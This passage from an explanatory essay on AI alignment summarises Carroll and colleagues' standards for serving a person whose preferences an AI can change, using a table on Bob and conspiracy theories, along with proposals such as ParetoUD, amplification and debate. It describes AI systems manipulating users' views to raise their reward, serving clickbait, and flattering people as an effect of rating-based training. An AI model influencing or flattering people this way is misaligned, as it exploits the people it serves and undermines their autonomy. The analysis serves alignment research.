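If a single policy is best by every reward function R_θ the person could come to have, the AI should follow it. If there is no such policy, Carroll and colleagues call the situation normatively ambiguous, and designers have to decide whose judgement counts.

In their central example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. At first he would give this a reward of −100, but seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who gives it 100. If the AI stops, he returns to his earlier views. Suppose that leaving him alone is worth 0 under either outlook and that the AI plans three steps ahead. The table applies their eight standards to Bob and gives a weakness of each. Derek, another of their characters, longs to be a poet but would be unhappy as one.

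| Standard | Whose judgement counts | Does the AI show Bob the theories? | Where it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Bob as he is at each step | Yes, for −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | It pays the AI to convert him |
| Final | Bob at the end | Yes, for 300 | It converts him even if the AI plans only one step ahead |
| Initial | Bob at the start | No | If he starts as a conspiracy theorist, the AI keeps him one |
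| Natural shifts | Bob as he would have become without the AI | No | It makes Derek a poet and keeps him miserable |
| Constrained real-time | Bob at each step, but the AI must not change how his views develop | No | It often allows the AI to do nothing at all |
| Myopic | Bob now, ignoring everything later | No | It serves clickbait, which pleases at once and destroys trust later |
| Privileged | The Bob that the designers consider correct | It depends on their choice | The designers have to choose, and the AI may still lead him away from that self |
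| ParetoUD | Every Bob, none of whom may do worse than with no AI | No | It often allows the AI to do nothing at all |

Several of these standards are already in use, at least approximately. Carroll and colleagues liken recommender systems that maximise clicks over time to the real-time standard. They liken the usual way of training chatbots on people's ratings to the final standard, because the rater judges an answer after it has affected her. They think this may help explain why chatbots flatter people.

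The initial standard can lock a person into her early preferences, though it looks safest because later changes in her can't affect the score. If a therapy chatbot learns the preferences of a patient who endorses unhealthy habits of thought, it may keep encouraging those habits when he would otherwise have begun to question them. The standard also leaves the AI some reasons to change the person. Judged by the young Derek's preferences, the AI should push him into poetry, and once he is a poet he loses 10 at every step. The natural-shifts standard, which is close to the idea of the uninfluenced person, fails in the same way.

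Adjusting the planning horizon does not solve the problem either. Carroll and colleagues prove that, if a person can change only once and irreversibly, the real-time standard favours changing her when the horizon is long enough and the average reward after the change is higher than the best available without it. A short horizon can also encourage harmful influence, as clickbait does.

The paper's own proposal, ParetoUD, accepts only policies that every version of the person would find at least as good as having no AI, and then picks one that no other acceptable policy improves on for all of them. It permits influence that all the versions welcome. However, it counts every version that the AI could bring about. If only the AI could turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, that version of Bob would still have a veto over how the AI treats the actual Bob.

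Carroll and colleagues assume throughout that the AI knows exactly how each version of the person evaluates everything, so the difficulties they raise don't come from a lack of information. They also note that the same rewards can describe a different case. Suppose the AI offers Bob physiotherapy that he hates at first and is later glad of, and he forgets the benefit whenever he stops. Many people would want the AI to persist in this case. Because the rewards are the same in both cases, no rule based on them alone can give the right answer in both.

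They say they are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help each other acceptably without having settled whose preferences count. They also suggest extending their model to represent directly what a person thinks about her own changes, which it can now express only indirectly. That could distinguish the physiotherapy from the conspiracy theories if Bob approved in advance of one change and not the other. But if he later disowned his approval, the AI would again have to choose between his earlier and later views.

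### Stopping nearer or naming a procedure

An AI told to maximise something indefinite will fill in the gaps, and its designers may not notice how. This is a reason to choose a target nearer to the machine in the causal chain. "An apricot on the plate" is more definite than "what she wants", and current models seem to have the same concept of it as people do. The AI will then serve the apricot even on a day when she wants a plum, but she can see that and change the instruction.

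Another nearer target is a person's approval of the AI's policy. Demski notes that people can judge that a policy will do good without checking that the variables in the AI's model match their own. If the person's standards of good reasoning allowed it, the AI might drop the concept of depression and treat the network of symptoms directly. What she can foresee would still limit her judgement of the policy. Wentworth makes an exception for AIs that only imitate people, which mostly avoid the pointers problem but inherit the shortcomings of the people they copy.

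Conservatism would let designers keep the distal target by confining the AI to cases where the candidate concepts agree. For example, a treatment that lets the brother sleep, lifts his mood and gets him back to work cures his depression on any account of what depression is. ParetoUD does something similar for a person's different selves. The drawback of both is that the more the concepts or selves diverge, the less the AI may do.

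The remaining possibility is to define the target as the result of a procedure, as Christiano's formula and QACI do. Demski lists several other such proposals, which he groups as ways of amplifying human judgement. In iterated amplification, the right answer is the one a person would give if she could consult other people who had the same help. In debate, it is the position that wins an idealised argument between AIs, judged by people. Coherent extrapolated volition is what people would think if they knew more, were somewhat smarter and had grown up longer together. Each proposal needs an abstract definition of better judgement and a practical method of reaching it.

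A procedure can return an answer where the person's present state contains none, as with the believer in ghosts, but the quality of the answer depends on the procedure. Demski attributes to Armstrong the hypothesis that every bad proposal has an objection that somebody can put into words, and debate can protect people from siren worlds only if this is true. One commenter was pessimistic about it, because people who reflected for long enough might notice important features of a plan that no debate of practical length could bring out. Different procedures might also lead the believer to different conclusions, so somebody would have to decide beforehand how long she gets to think, what she may read and whom she may talk to.
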